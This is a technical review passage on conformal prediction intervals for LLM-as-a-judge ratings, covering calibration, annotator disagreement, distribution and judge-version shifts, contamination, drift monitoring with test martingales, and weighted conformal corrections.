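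Rounding raised coverage substantially and barely changed average width. For R2CCP on CosmosQA with GPT-4o mini, coverage rose from 85.9% to 89.5%, and width fell from 2.96 to 2.93. The largest gains were on the reasoning sets, where valid ratings are one point apart rather than a third of a point. With Qwen2.5, LVD's coverage on e-SNLI rose from 86.0% to 95.5%.

Average width is a misleading measure of the effect of rounding, because it can fall even when the intervals include more valid ratings. Suppose one interval runs from 2.2 to 3.9 and another from 1.6 to 4.4. Rounding turns both into 2 to 4, so the average width falls from 2.25 to 2. But the first interval now contains three valid ratings instead of one, and the second still contains three, so the total rises from four to six. Counting the valid ratings in each interval would be a fairer measure.

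Rounding outward doesn't repair a faulty calibration. With it, CHR's coverage on CosmosQA rose from 73.1% to 82.5%, still well short of the target. Rounding inward is enough if the original intervals are valid.

### The midpoint as a corrected score

Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's rating with the midpoint of the R2CCP interval. For GPT-4o mini on SummEval fluency, this reduced the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Averaging the ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, reduced it only to 3.41.

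Most of this improvement comes from removing a constant bias. GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings were off by almost two points on average, and any regression fitted to human ratings would correct that. The midpoints' rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.33. If the ordinary correlation is similar, the variance of the human ratings is at most 0.44/(1 − 0.33²), or about 0.50. Predicting the average human rating for every summary, without using the judge, would therefore have a squared error of about 0.5 or less.

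On the reasoning sets, using the interval's midpoint as the score often made it worse. Over the three judges, four datasets and two prompt formats, the midpoint lowered the mean squared error in 13 of 24 cases but raised the mean absolute error in 18. With DeepSeek on GSM8K and the SocREval prompt, for example, the absolute error rose from 0.63 to 1.05. Wide intervals make this likely, because the midpoint of a 3-point interval on a scale from 1 to 5 must lie between 2.5 and 3.5, even if the right rating is 1 or 5. A developer who wants a better single score can use the head's predicted mean, which doesn't have this limit.

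Showing the interval to the judge and asking it to rate again had little effect. On CosmosQA, the squared error fell from 2.20 to 2.19. The judge sometimes kept a rating of 4 when the interval ran from 4.33 to 5, because it could give only whole numbers and treated 5 as too high. When it could give fractions, it usually moved its rating to the nearest end of the interval.

### Intervals around the raw rating

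Gupta and Kumar also tested GPT-4o mini on SummEval, but without a fitted head, so comparing their results with those of R2CCP indicates what the head adds. Their widths in the table are their average set sizes minus one, because a set of whole ratings from 2 to 4 contains three ratings but spans two points. The R2CCP widths are after rounding.

| Criterion | Around the raw rating: width (coverage) | R2CCP head: width (coverage) |
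|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.51 (97.1%) | 2.62 (92.8%) |
| Relevance | 2.17 (92.8%) | 1.97 (93.4%) |
| Consistency | 3.76 (94.2%) | 0.68 (92.2%) |
| Fluency | 3.99 (99.5%) | 0.91 (91.0%) |

The differences are largest for consistency and fluency, where the bias that the head can subtract is large compared with the spread of the human ratings. The comparison is not exact, because Gupta and Kumar used fewer summaries, their own prompts and human means rounded to whole numbers, but these choices are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in width.

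Gupta and Kumar conclude that reliability depends more on the criterion than on the judge, and that fluency and consistency ratings are unreliable. R2CCP's results suggest that much of this unreliability is bias that can be corrected.

They also propose using set size to decide which texts need a human rater. They report a rank correlation of 0.58 between set size and the judge's error, and find that different judges tend to give large sets to the same documents. But for a given judge, criterion and calibration set, every text has the same threshold, so the size depends only on how close the rating is to an end of the scale. With a threshold of 2, a rating of 3 always gets five labels and a rating of 5 always gets three. Judges that give similar ratings will therefore produce sets of similar size, whether or not the document is hard to rate.

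The correlation of 0.58 also pools all judges and criteria, so it partly reflects that criteria with larger errors have larger thresholds. Within single criteria, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34. Interval widths can identify the difficult texts only if they depend on more than the rating, as in CQR or the query-dependent thresholds described earlier.

### Combining several judges

*Robust Conformal Consensus* combines the intervals of the same three judges. Its procedure has three steps:

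1. Use 40% of the data to build a separate interval method for each judge.
2. Average the lower ends and the upper ends of the three intervals, with more weight for judges that have tended to agree with the others.
3. On another 10% of the data, measure how far the human rating falls outside the averaged interval, and widen or narrow the interval by the conformal threshold.

The remaining 50% is for testing. The last step calibrates the intervals as in CQR, but with the averaged ends in place of the percentiles. This guarantees 90% coverage if the weights and the individual intervals don't depend on the 10% used for calibration.

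The paper also assumes that the judges are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the outputs of GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 would leave their joint distribution unchanged. This is false. On fluency, the squared errors of the three judges' ratings ranged from 2.84 to 4.48. If the judges were exchangeable, there would also be no reason to weight them unequally. The coverage proof does not use this assumption. It requires only that the texts are exchangeable, so the three judges of each text can differ greatly.

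However, the reported results do not fit the theorem. With CHR, the combined intervals covered 74.0% of the ratings on CosmosQA and 71.4% on e-SNLI. The final calibration should have raised both to at least 90%, even with only 20 labels. In every case, the combined coverage before rounding was also within about one percentage point of the average of the three judges' separate coverages (74.1% for CHR on CosmosQA). The single-judge results match those of Sheng and colleagues to the last digit, although Sheng and colleagues used a calibration share of 50%. These results are therefore not good evidence about whether combining judges helps.

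A more direct approach would be to give one head the logits of all three judges, 15 numbers per text. The head could then learn how to weight each judge and correct its bias. A ridge head would also allow the exact full conformal interval to be computed without splitting the labels into three parts.

### When annotators disagree

Three other annotators would often have given a summary a different mean rating. The coverage guarantee applies to means of three ratings collected in the same way, not to a single person's rating or the average opinion of a large group.

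Sheng and colleagues measured how well people predict the mean rating by building an interval around the rating of one randomly chosen annotator. They conclude that R2CCP consistently matches or outperforms this baseline. For coherence, though, the annotator's interval was narrower (2.00 points, against 2.17 to 2.65 for R2CCP) and had higher coverage (95.6%, against 86% to 90%).

The comparison favours the annotator, because the annotator's own rating makes up a third of the mean. If raters' errors are independent and equally large, with standard deviation σ, the difference between one of the three ratings and their mean has a standard deviation of 0.82σ. For a fourth person's rating, the difference from that mean would have a standard deviation of 1.15σ, or 41% more. An interval around a fourth person's coherence rating would then be about 2.8 points wide. That is wider than the interval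 for any of the three judges, but its coverage would also be higher.

For a rough calculation, suppose the judge's interval is 2.4 points wide with 90% coverage, all errors are normal, and σ is about 0.7, as the annotator's results for coherence suggest. The interval's coverage then depends on which human quantity is used as the label.

| Human quantity | Chance that the interval contains it |
|---|---|
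| Mean of three raters | 90% |
| Average over a very large group of raters | 95% |
| Rating of one new person | 80% |

Disagreement among raters also limits how narrow an interval can be. Even if a judge predicted a large group's average rating exactly, its interval would have to be 1.33 points wide to cover the mean of three raters 90% of the time. With ten raters per text, this minimum would fall to 0.73. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more raters per text and more texts.

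A mean can also hide disagreement among annotators. If three annotators rate a text 1, 5 and 5, the mean is 3⅔, and an interval from 3 to 4⅓ contains it but none of the three ratings. A developer who cares about individual opinions can use one randomly chosen rating per text as the label. The guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen annotator's rating, and the intervals will usually be wider.

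None of these choices corrects a bias that the annotators share. Sheng and colleagues warn that if annotators underrate certain styles of writing, the intervals will reproduce the bias. Coverage will still be 90%, because it measures agreement with those annotators.

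## How does exchangeability fail for a deployed model, and can the failure be detected?

Intervals calibrated on SummEval cover 90% of new ratings if the new summaries resemble the labelled ones and neither the judge nor the annotators change. The rank argument requires that the labelled texts and the new one be exchangeable and that the same formula be used to compute every text's residual. Campos and colleagues call exchangeability unrealistic in many language applications.

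### New topics, users and systems

Suppose 80% of the calibration prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and the intervals contain the human rating for 97.5% of the easy prompts and 60% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.90. If new users then raise the share of hard prompts to half, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.975 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7875.

The new residual comes from a hard prompt more often than the calibration residuals do, so it is more likely to have a high rank, even though the intervals and the judge's accuracy on each kind of prompt have not changed. A shift toward fewer hard prompts makes the intervals wider than necessary. With only 5% hard prompts, coverage would be 95.6%.

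In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) measured this effect for eight judges by calibrating on one type of task and testing on another. The sets were meant to contain the correct one of two labels 90% of the time. Across 336 such transfers, unadjusted conformal prediction averaged 88.2% coverage and fell below 90% in 128 of them. Some of those shortfalls are probably due to chance. In a separate set of 336 artificial shifts, even a method given the exact change in the mix fell below 90% in 27 cases.

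The loss can be far larger when the subjects differ more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, calibrated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on psychology questions and tested it on mathematics. The sets were supposed to miss the correct answer at most 28% of the time, but they missed it 83% of the time.

A new system can cause the same problem as a new topic. If a developer calibrates a judge on one chatbot's answers and then uses it to score another's, the judge's typical errors may differ between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that even moderate differences in the judge's error rates between models can materially distort accuracy estimates made this way, especially when the estimates are used to compare the models.

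A frozen judge's pretraining data need not resemble the texts it scores. A judge trained mostly on English can give valid intervals for Welsh summaries if the calibration summaries are also Welsh. Coverage may fail when the developer calibrates on English summaries and then scores Welsh ones.

### A judge that changes

After a model update, the ranking compares a residual computed with the new version's formula to calibration residuals computed with the old version's. This mismatch exists even if the texts are exchangeable.

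An update that adds a constant to every score lowers coverage by an amount that depends on the size of the shift. With normal residuals centred on zero and a 90% target, a shift of 0.3 residual standard deviations lowers coverage only to 88.5%. A shift of one standard deviation lowers it to 74%, and a shift of two lowers it to 36%.

Real model updates can do more than add a constant to every score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows how far the average score moved, in standard deviations of the scores, and how much of the top 30% of proposals changed.

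| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and the number of defects it listed separated sound proposals from flawed ones. It failed in converting that assessment into a score, and rewording the prompt partly fixed this.

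Recalibrating on new data would restore coverage after any of these updates, but with the new Mistral version the intervals would be about as wide as without a judge. A head trained on the hidden states might give narrower intervals, because the model evidently still distinguished the proposals. The developer would have to refit the head for the new version, since hidden states may not be comparable between versions.

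### Calibration items in the training data

Calibration residuals are also misleading if the judge was trained on the calibration items, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how common such contamination can be. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it answered. They counted a test item as leaked if a model wrote out the item's full question and reference answer when neither was in the prompt.

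ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the test items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. None of the four reproduced any of MATH-500. Because the test doesn't count paraphrases, a result of zero doesn't rule out contamination.

GSM8K is also the source of one of Sheng and colleagues' reasoning sets. A judge trained on a problem's reference answer would probably be more accurate on that problem than on a new one, even if its training data didn't include people's ratings of the solution being judged. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on clean data solved 42.5% of the problems in six benchmarks on average, and the same model solved 53.3% when the fine-tuning data included three copies of those benchmarks.

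*Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) gives a worst-case bound that also applies to split conformal prediction in general. If the model has seen all but c of the n calibration items, the error rate is at most α(n + 1)/(c + 1). The table gives the resulting coverage for 500 labels and α = 0.1.

| Contaminated labels | Guaranteed coverage |
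|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 87.5% |
| 250 | 80.0% |
| 400 | 50.4% |

In the worst case, every contaminated item has a residual of zero. With 400 such items, the threshold is the 451st smallest of 500 residuals, which is the 51st smallest of the 100 clean ones. Coverage is therefore 51/101, or just over 50%. Real contamination should lower coverage less, because a judge that has seen an item can still mispredict its rating.

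### Human standards that drift

Annotators can change how they rate even when the texts and the judge stay the same. For example, a company may tell them to penalize long answers. New labels then follow a different rule from the calibration labels, so the pairs of text and label are no longer exchangeable.

If annotators become half a point stricter, each residual y − ŷ falls by half a point, just as it would if the judge became half a point more lenient. With a residual standard deviation of 0.5, coverage falls from 90% to 74%. If the judge also becomes half a point stricter, the two changes cancel.

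*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term judge drift for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy, whether the cause is a new policy, new user behaviour or a new mix of cases. Its experiments show that updating the judge's prompt can recover performance. Because they induce the drift deliberately, they don't show how quickly human standards change in practice.

### Several outputs from one source text

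SummEval contains 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. If the judge misunderstands an article, it may misjudge all 16, so the residuals are not independent. Gupta and Kumar found that judges comparing pairs of summaries sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but only for a minority of articles.

A random split of the 1,600 summaries is still exchangeable, but it tests the judge on articles that also appear in the calibration half. A summary of a new article differs because none of the labelled summaries shares its source.

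The average coverage for new articles hardly changes. In the extreme case where all 16 summaries of an article have the same residual, the 1,600 labels are equivalent to 100. The threshold is the 1,441st smallest residual, which belongs to the article with the 91st smallest residual, so coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%.

The larger problem is that coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. With 1,600 independent labels, its standard deviation would be about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100 it would be 3.0. If misses on the same article have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,600 labels are only as informative as about 400 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 1.5 points. A developer can restore the exact guarantee by drawing one summary per article at random, which leaves 100 labels. Testing on articles not used for calibration shows how coverage varies in realistic use.

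### Selecting and optimizing on the score

Developers often generate several outputs and keep the one the judge scores highest. That output is not a random draw, since it may have won partly because the judge overrated it.

Suppose the human ratings of ten candidate summaries have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge's scores equal those ratings plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The threshold for a randomly chosen summary is 0.82. For the summary with the highest judge score, the judge's error averages +0.54, and coverage falls to about 75%.

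A regression head avoids the problem in this example. Half the variation in the scores is error, so for a score one point above average, the head predicts a rating only half a point above average. Its remaining error is unrelated to the score, so choosing the highest score leaves coverage at 90%. This holds only if score and rating are related in the same way for the candidates as for the labelled texts.

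That relation can fail when someone revises texts to raise the score. A writer might learn that the judge gives higher scores to confident language and add it without improving the content. Repeated revision can also produce texts unlike any in the calibration set, whereas selection is limited to existing outputs.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Zhang and Yang found no moderate or large gain specific to one judge after six rounds of revision, although they did not test methods that keep a shared context between rounds. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared coding agents on 89 familiar benchmark tasks and modified versions of them. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on the modified tasks. This suggests its developers had optimized for the benchmark, although the modified tasks may also have been harder.

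### Whether full conformal prediction is more exposed

Full conformal prediction includes the shifted query in the fit, but only in that query's own refits, so it can't affect the intervals of later queries. With fitted or studentised residuals, an unusual query gets a wider interval. The extra width helps but doesn't guarantee coverage, and it does not appear if the query looks ordinary and only the raters have changed.

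Full conformal prediction is more vulnerable to out-of-date labels than split conformal prediction, because it needs all its labels to be exchangeable with the new one. Split conformal prediction needs only its calibration labels to be exchangeable with the new one, so the labels used for fitting can be out of date.

Suppose a developer has 400 ratings from last year and 100 from this month, and raters became half a point stricter in between. The residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the split method fits on the old ratings and calibrates on the new ones, its intervals extend about 1.14 points to either side of the prediction and cover 90% of new ratings. A full conformal head that treats all 500 ratings alike gives intervals that extend only about 0.89 points to either side, but they cover 83% of new ratings.

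The developer can instead freeze a head fitted on last year's ratings and use full conformal prediction on this month's 100 ratings to correct the head's average error. The intervals then extend only about 0.83 to either side and keep the coverage guarantee.

### Testing one query at a time

Selective Conformal Uncertainty, or SConU, tests whether a query fits the calibration set before answering it. Wang and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty u about each question by the entropy of its answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. The p-value of a new question is

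p = (1 + the number of calibration questions with uncertainty of at least u)/(n + 1).

If p is at most a chosen level δ, the system declines to answer. In the experiment with psychology and mathematics, this reduced the error rate on mathematics from 83% to 15%, well below the 28% limit.

The 15% applies only to the questions that the system still answered. Wang and colleagues set δ equal to the permitted error rate, so when that rate is 28%, the test rejects about 28% of questions even without a shift. The remaining questions are those with lower model uncertainty, which are probably easier.

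A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set contains the correct answer. The result is not a valid p-value in general, though Wang and colleagues also present it as one. Because SConU-Pro counts fewer questions, its value is never larger than the ordinary p-value and is often smaller. If the model misses 28% of the calibration questions and the misses are spread evenly over the range of uncertainty, the test declines about 39% of ordinary questions. If the misses are the most uncertain questions, it declines about 56%.

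They also report small violations within single subjects, such as an error rate of 10.2% against a 10% target for health questions. Random splits of one subject are exchangeable, so shift cannot explain these violations. The error rate varied by 2.85 percentage points between splits, close to the 2.7 expected from chance alone.

The test can't identify confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be equally uncertain about two questions, yet get nearly all its answers right on one and nearly all wrong on the other. This is a serious limitation for judges, which are often confident when they are wrong.

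It also can't detect a change in the mix of prompts. In the example with easy and hard prompts, a fifth of the calibration prompts were hard, so no single hard prompt looks unusual. Only a run of prompts can show that hard ones have become more common.

### Monitoring a stream

A conformal test martingale looks for such changes by betting against exchangeability. It works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
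2. Before each new text arrives, choose a bet η between −2 and 2.
3. Compute a score for the text, such as the judge's uncertainty, and the p-value p of its rank among the earlier scores, with ties broken at random.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + η(p − 1/2).
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each factor then averages 1, so no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs. An ordinary test repeated after every observation has no such bound. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a rolling test at the 5% level raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

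Suppose the monitor can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, and 20% of prompts were known to be hard at calibration. It multiplies its wealth by 2.5 for each hard prompt and by 0.625 for each easy one. Before the shift, the average factor is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. Once half the prompts are hard, the wealth typically grows by 25% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 14 prompts.

The figure of 14 prompts assumes that the shift happens at the start. A bet can be fair on average and still usually lose money, because occasional large gains balance frequent losses. After 100 ordinary prompts, the wealth would typically be about four billionths of its starting value, and the alarm would then need about 100 prompts after the shift.

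Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address this by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors, each of which holds cash until its own starting time. A bettor that starts just after the shift therefore still has all its initial wealth. In their experiments, an earlier method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary observations, while their method's delay hardly changed. After 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary observations, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than the earlier methods.

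The evidence for a shift weakens as scores from after the shift join the pool of earlier scores, because later ones then stop looking unusual. Comparing every new score with a fixed reference sample avoids this, but the sample only approximates the true distribution. Liu and colleagues therefore use a betting rule that allows for this uncertainty. With 500 reference texts and 95% confidence in the sample, a bet gains only if the average p-value differs from 1/2 by more than about 0.06. The reference texts need no human ratings, so the sample can be much larger. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact distribution of the next rank from the ranks so far.

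A shift towards easy prompts also breaks exchangeability, so an alarm does not mean that coverage has fallen. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values so that a monitor can adapt to some changes in the inputs.

The lack of an alarm does not rule out a harmful shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that a martingale that ranks new data only against the stream misses a shift present from the start, because the shifted data are exchangeable with one another. Even when the shift came slightly later and cut a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, the martingale detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

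### What old labels can reveal

A developer can detect a changed judge without collecting new human ratings. Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-rated texts, called anchors, and uses a martingale to monitor the difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings. New users or a worse chatbot can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move this difference systematically.

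The monitor detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the alarm for the chatbot being evaluated, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

The anchors should resemble the texts in use. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Gemma version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on specially constructed anchors but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals. About 200 judge calls on suitable anchors were enough to show whether an update had shifted the scores, changed the ranking of the texts or left the judge unable to distinguish between them.

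For selected or optimized outputs, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests checking what share of scores fall outside the range of the labelled scores. If the share is large, the calibration data provide little information about the outputs in use. However, a text can exploit the judge and still score within the range.

### What needs new labels

Anchors and unlabelled texts cannot reveal a change in human standards, because the anchors keep their old ratings and the texts and scores look the same whether or not people have become stricter. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) makes a similar distinction for martingales. It uses scores based on inputs alone to detect covariate shift, and scores that also use the label to detect a change in the relation between input and label.

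Shihab and Afrin prove that if there are two possible labels and people's standards may change in any way, a method without new labels can guarantee 90% coverage only by returning at least 1.8 labels on average. It must therefore return both labels at least 80% of the time, which makes it nearly useless.

With new labels, the developer can monitor coverage directly by betting on whether each interval contains the human rating. If coverage has fallen from 90% to 78.75%, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 2.125 for each miss and by 0.875 for each hit, and the wealth typically reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 55 ratings. If people rate one in 50 texts, chosen at random, the alarm comes after about 2,750 texts. The sample has to be random, because rating only the texts that users complain about would make coverage look worse than it is.

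## Which corrections restore coverage after a shift, and what do they cost?

In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, coverage fell from 90% to 78.75% when the share of hard prompts rose from 20% to 50%. A developer who knows the new mix can still get valid intervals from the old labels by weighting the calibration residuals. Hard prompts are now 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as common as they were at calibration, and easy ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as common, so each hard prompt's residual should get a weight of 2.5 and each easy prompt's a weight of 0.625. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that such weights restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where the distribution of queries changes but the relation between query and label does not.

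### Weighted conformal prediction

Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability density of query x in use divided by its density at calibration. Suppose someone shows us the n + 1 points without revealing which is the new one. If it is point i, the joint density of the data is the product of all n + 1 calibration densities, multiplied by w(xᵢ). The product is the same whichever point is new, so

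P(point i is the new one) = w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

Without a shift, every weight is 1, so each point has 1/(n + 1) of the total weight. The method replaces counts with weights, keeping a candidate label if the points with residuals at least as large as the candidate's, including the new point, account for more than a fraction α of the total weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration prompts are easy and 20 are hard. Each group then has a total weight of 50. A new hard prompt adds 2.5, so the threshold is the smallest residual at which the accumulated weight reaches 0.9 × 102.5 = 92.25. A new easy prompt adds 0.625, so the required weight is 0.9 × 100.625 ≈ 90.56. If a new prompt's weight is more than a ninth of the total calibration weight, no finite threshold is enough, and the interval is the whole scale.

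Suppose the original threshold was 1 rating point and the errors within each group are normal. The weighted threshold is then about 1.52 points, so every interval is about 52% wider. Coverage is 99.9% for easy prompts and 80% for hard ones, which averages 90% in the new mix.

Separate thresholds for the two groups would do better here. They would be 0.73 and 1.95, or 1.34 on average, and would give 90% coverage in each group whatever the mix. Weighting is more useful when the developer can't divide the queries into a few groups with enough labels in each.

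### How many labels the weights leave

Weighting relies more heavily on some labels than on others, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² = 100²/(80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000/156.25 = 64.

Tibshirani and colleagues checked this formula in an experiment on aircraft wing noise. They created a shift by resampling the test points, which lowered the average coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction to 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%. With these weights, coverage varied more across random splits than it did without a shift, and about as much as with an unweighted calibration set of the effective size.

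For the easy and hard prompts, the formula is too optimistic. Nearly all the misses are on hard prompts, so the 20 hard labels largely determine the threshold. The standard deviation of coverage is about 4.6 percentage points, the same as with about 42 ordinary labels, whereas 100 ordinary labels would give 3.0.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives an effective sample size that allows for this. It is the number of labels divided by the average weight of the fraction α of new prompts with the largest weights, where α is the permitted error rate. Here α = 0.1 and half the new prompts are hard, so the top tenth all have weight 2.5 and the effective size is 100/2.5 = 40.

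The same measure can be much smaller than one based on the largest weight. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the calibration data to 1% of the new queries. The largest weight is 21, but the average over the top 5% is only 5.2, because the subgroup is a small part of that 5%.

The earlier *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) showed the extra variation on four datasets, but its bound contained an unknown constant, so nobody could use it to certify a particular calibration set. The new bounds have no such constant. For the easy and hard prompts with 1,000 labels, they guarantee at least 85.7% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. With weights of up to 4 and a 5% error rate, the simplest bound becomes informative only at 9,600 labels, while a sharper one does so at 1,100.

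Some of the loss is unavoidable. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which all new queries are of one kind and the developer knows the likelihood ratio exactly. In that problem, no rule for choosing the threshold can make the typical coverage error shrink faster than √(W/n), where W is the average squared weight at calibration. Weighted conformal prediction achieves this rate. In the easy-and-hard example, W is 1.5625, so n/W is again 64. If the new queries are of K kinds and each needs its own threshold, each kind has only n/(WK) labels on average.

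### Estimating the weights for text

Developers rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it without new labels by training a classifier to distinguish calibration queries from deployment queries. If the classifier gives a query probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). The relative sizes of the two samples multiply every weight by the same constant, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

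Estimating the weights with a classifier worked well for Tibshirani and colleagues on data with five features, where average coverage was 91.0% with either logistic regression or random forests. The random forests sometimes gave a query a probability of exactly 1, and hence an infinite weight, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even then, some random-forest intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

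Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features, and many small shifts add up. Suppose 384 independent, normally distributed features each move by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best possible classifier for separating original from shifted texts would misclassify about 16% of them, but the average squared weight would be e^3.84, or about 46. Even with perfectly known weights, 500 labels would then carry only about as much information as 11 unweighted ones. With 4,096 features shifted by the same amount, they would carry essentially none.

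Error in estimating the weights adds to this. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, which limits the lost coverage to half the average absolute error in the weights. If the developer thinks 40% of the new prompts are hard when 50% are, the bound on the loss is 10 percentage points. With normal errors as above, the actual loss would be about 2.5 points.

Weights based on fewer features avoid much of the difficulty. If only the mix of task types has changed, and not the texts within each type, the likelihood ratio depends on the task type alone, so the developer needs only the new share of each type. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case with two hospitals, where one needs to tell the other only the fraction of its patients in each group.

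### Weighting a full conformal fit

In full conformal prediction, the developer refits the head with each candidate label as before and applies the same weighted rule to the residuals. The weights depend only on the queries, so they don't change with the candidate label.

The exact ridge formula also still applies with weights. When the conditions for a single interval hold, the interval's upper end is the first upper changepoint at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total. The lower end is found the same way from the other side. Weighting therefore adds almost no computation to a ridge head.

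The weights can also be used to fit the regression. Tibshirani and colleagues fitted theirs to the original distribution without adjusting it for the shift, which made the intervals longer than necessary. A weighted regression remains symmetric if each text's weight depends on its content and not on its position in the data, and if the fit includes the new query with its own weight.

### Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction

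Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt weighting to prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert the calibration prompts and a batch of unlabelled new prompts into embeddings with a small language model.
2. Train a classifier to separate the two groups, and use its probabilities to compute a weight for each calibration prompt.
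3. Replace the new prompt's own weight with a fixed value λ, by default the largest calibration weight.
4. Compute one weighted threshold and use it for the whole batch.

The third step prevents a very large weight on a new prompt from forcing the prediction set to include every answer, but it also weakens the guarantee. For a prompt whose true weight is at most λ, the set is at least as large as the one from weighted conformal prediction. With exact ratios, coverage can therefore fall short of the target by at most the share of new prompts whose weight exceeds λ, which can be large after a severe shift. Even with the default, the method still returns every answer at a 90% target if the effective sample size is below 9.

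Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, with six possible answers per question. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. The 16 open models they used, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are much weaker than current ones. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and below it on more than half the pairs for several models. The new method raised median coverage for every model, with modestly larger prediction sets, and raised coverage most on the pairs where it had been lowest.

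Lin and colleagues take this last result as evidence that the method responds to the shift rather than just enlarging every set. But raising all the thresholds by the same amount would also help the worst pairs most, because they have the most room to improve. A better test would compare the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter target that gives sets of the same average size. In Lin and colleagues' tests, smaller values of λ gave lower coverage on strongly shifted pairs, so part of the improvement may come from λ rather than from the weights on the calibration prompts.

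The weighting method needs a batch of new prompts before it can set a threshold, and its weights go out of date if the prompts keep changing. *CoFact* (2026), which aims to control false claims in language-model answers, addresses this by continually updating the estimated ratio used for the weights.

### Weights chosen in advance

When human standards change, no ratio of query densities can correct the intervals. Barber and colleagues let the developer choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each label, for instance according to its age, while the new point has weight 1. These weights must not depend on the data. Coverage is then at least

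1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of the list of all n + 1 residuals before and after the new point and point i trade places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights.

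The bound depends on the residuals, not on the texts, so the topics can change completely without loss of coverage if the judge's errors keep the same distribution.

In the earlier example, the developer had 400 ratings from last year and 100 from this month, and the raters had become half a point stricter, or one standard deviation of the residuals. The table shows approximate results for a head fitted on separate ratings from last year, with a 90% coverage target.

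| Weight on each old rating | Effective sample size | Distance to either side | Coverage of new ratings | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 79% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 0.95 | 81% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 188 | 1.07 | 87% | 79% |
| 0 | 100 | 1.14 | 90% | 90% |

The bound is pessimistic, and the developer can't compute it without knowing how far the residuals have moved. Discarding the old ratings is best here because the change was sudden and 100 new labels are enough. Intermediate weights make more sense when standards drift gradually and no large set of labels is fully up to date.

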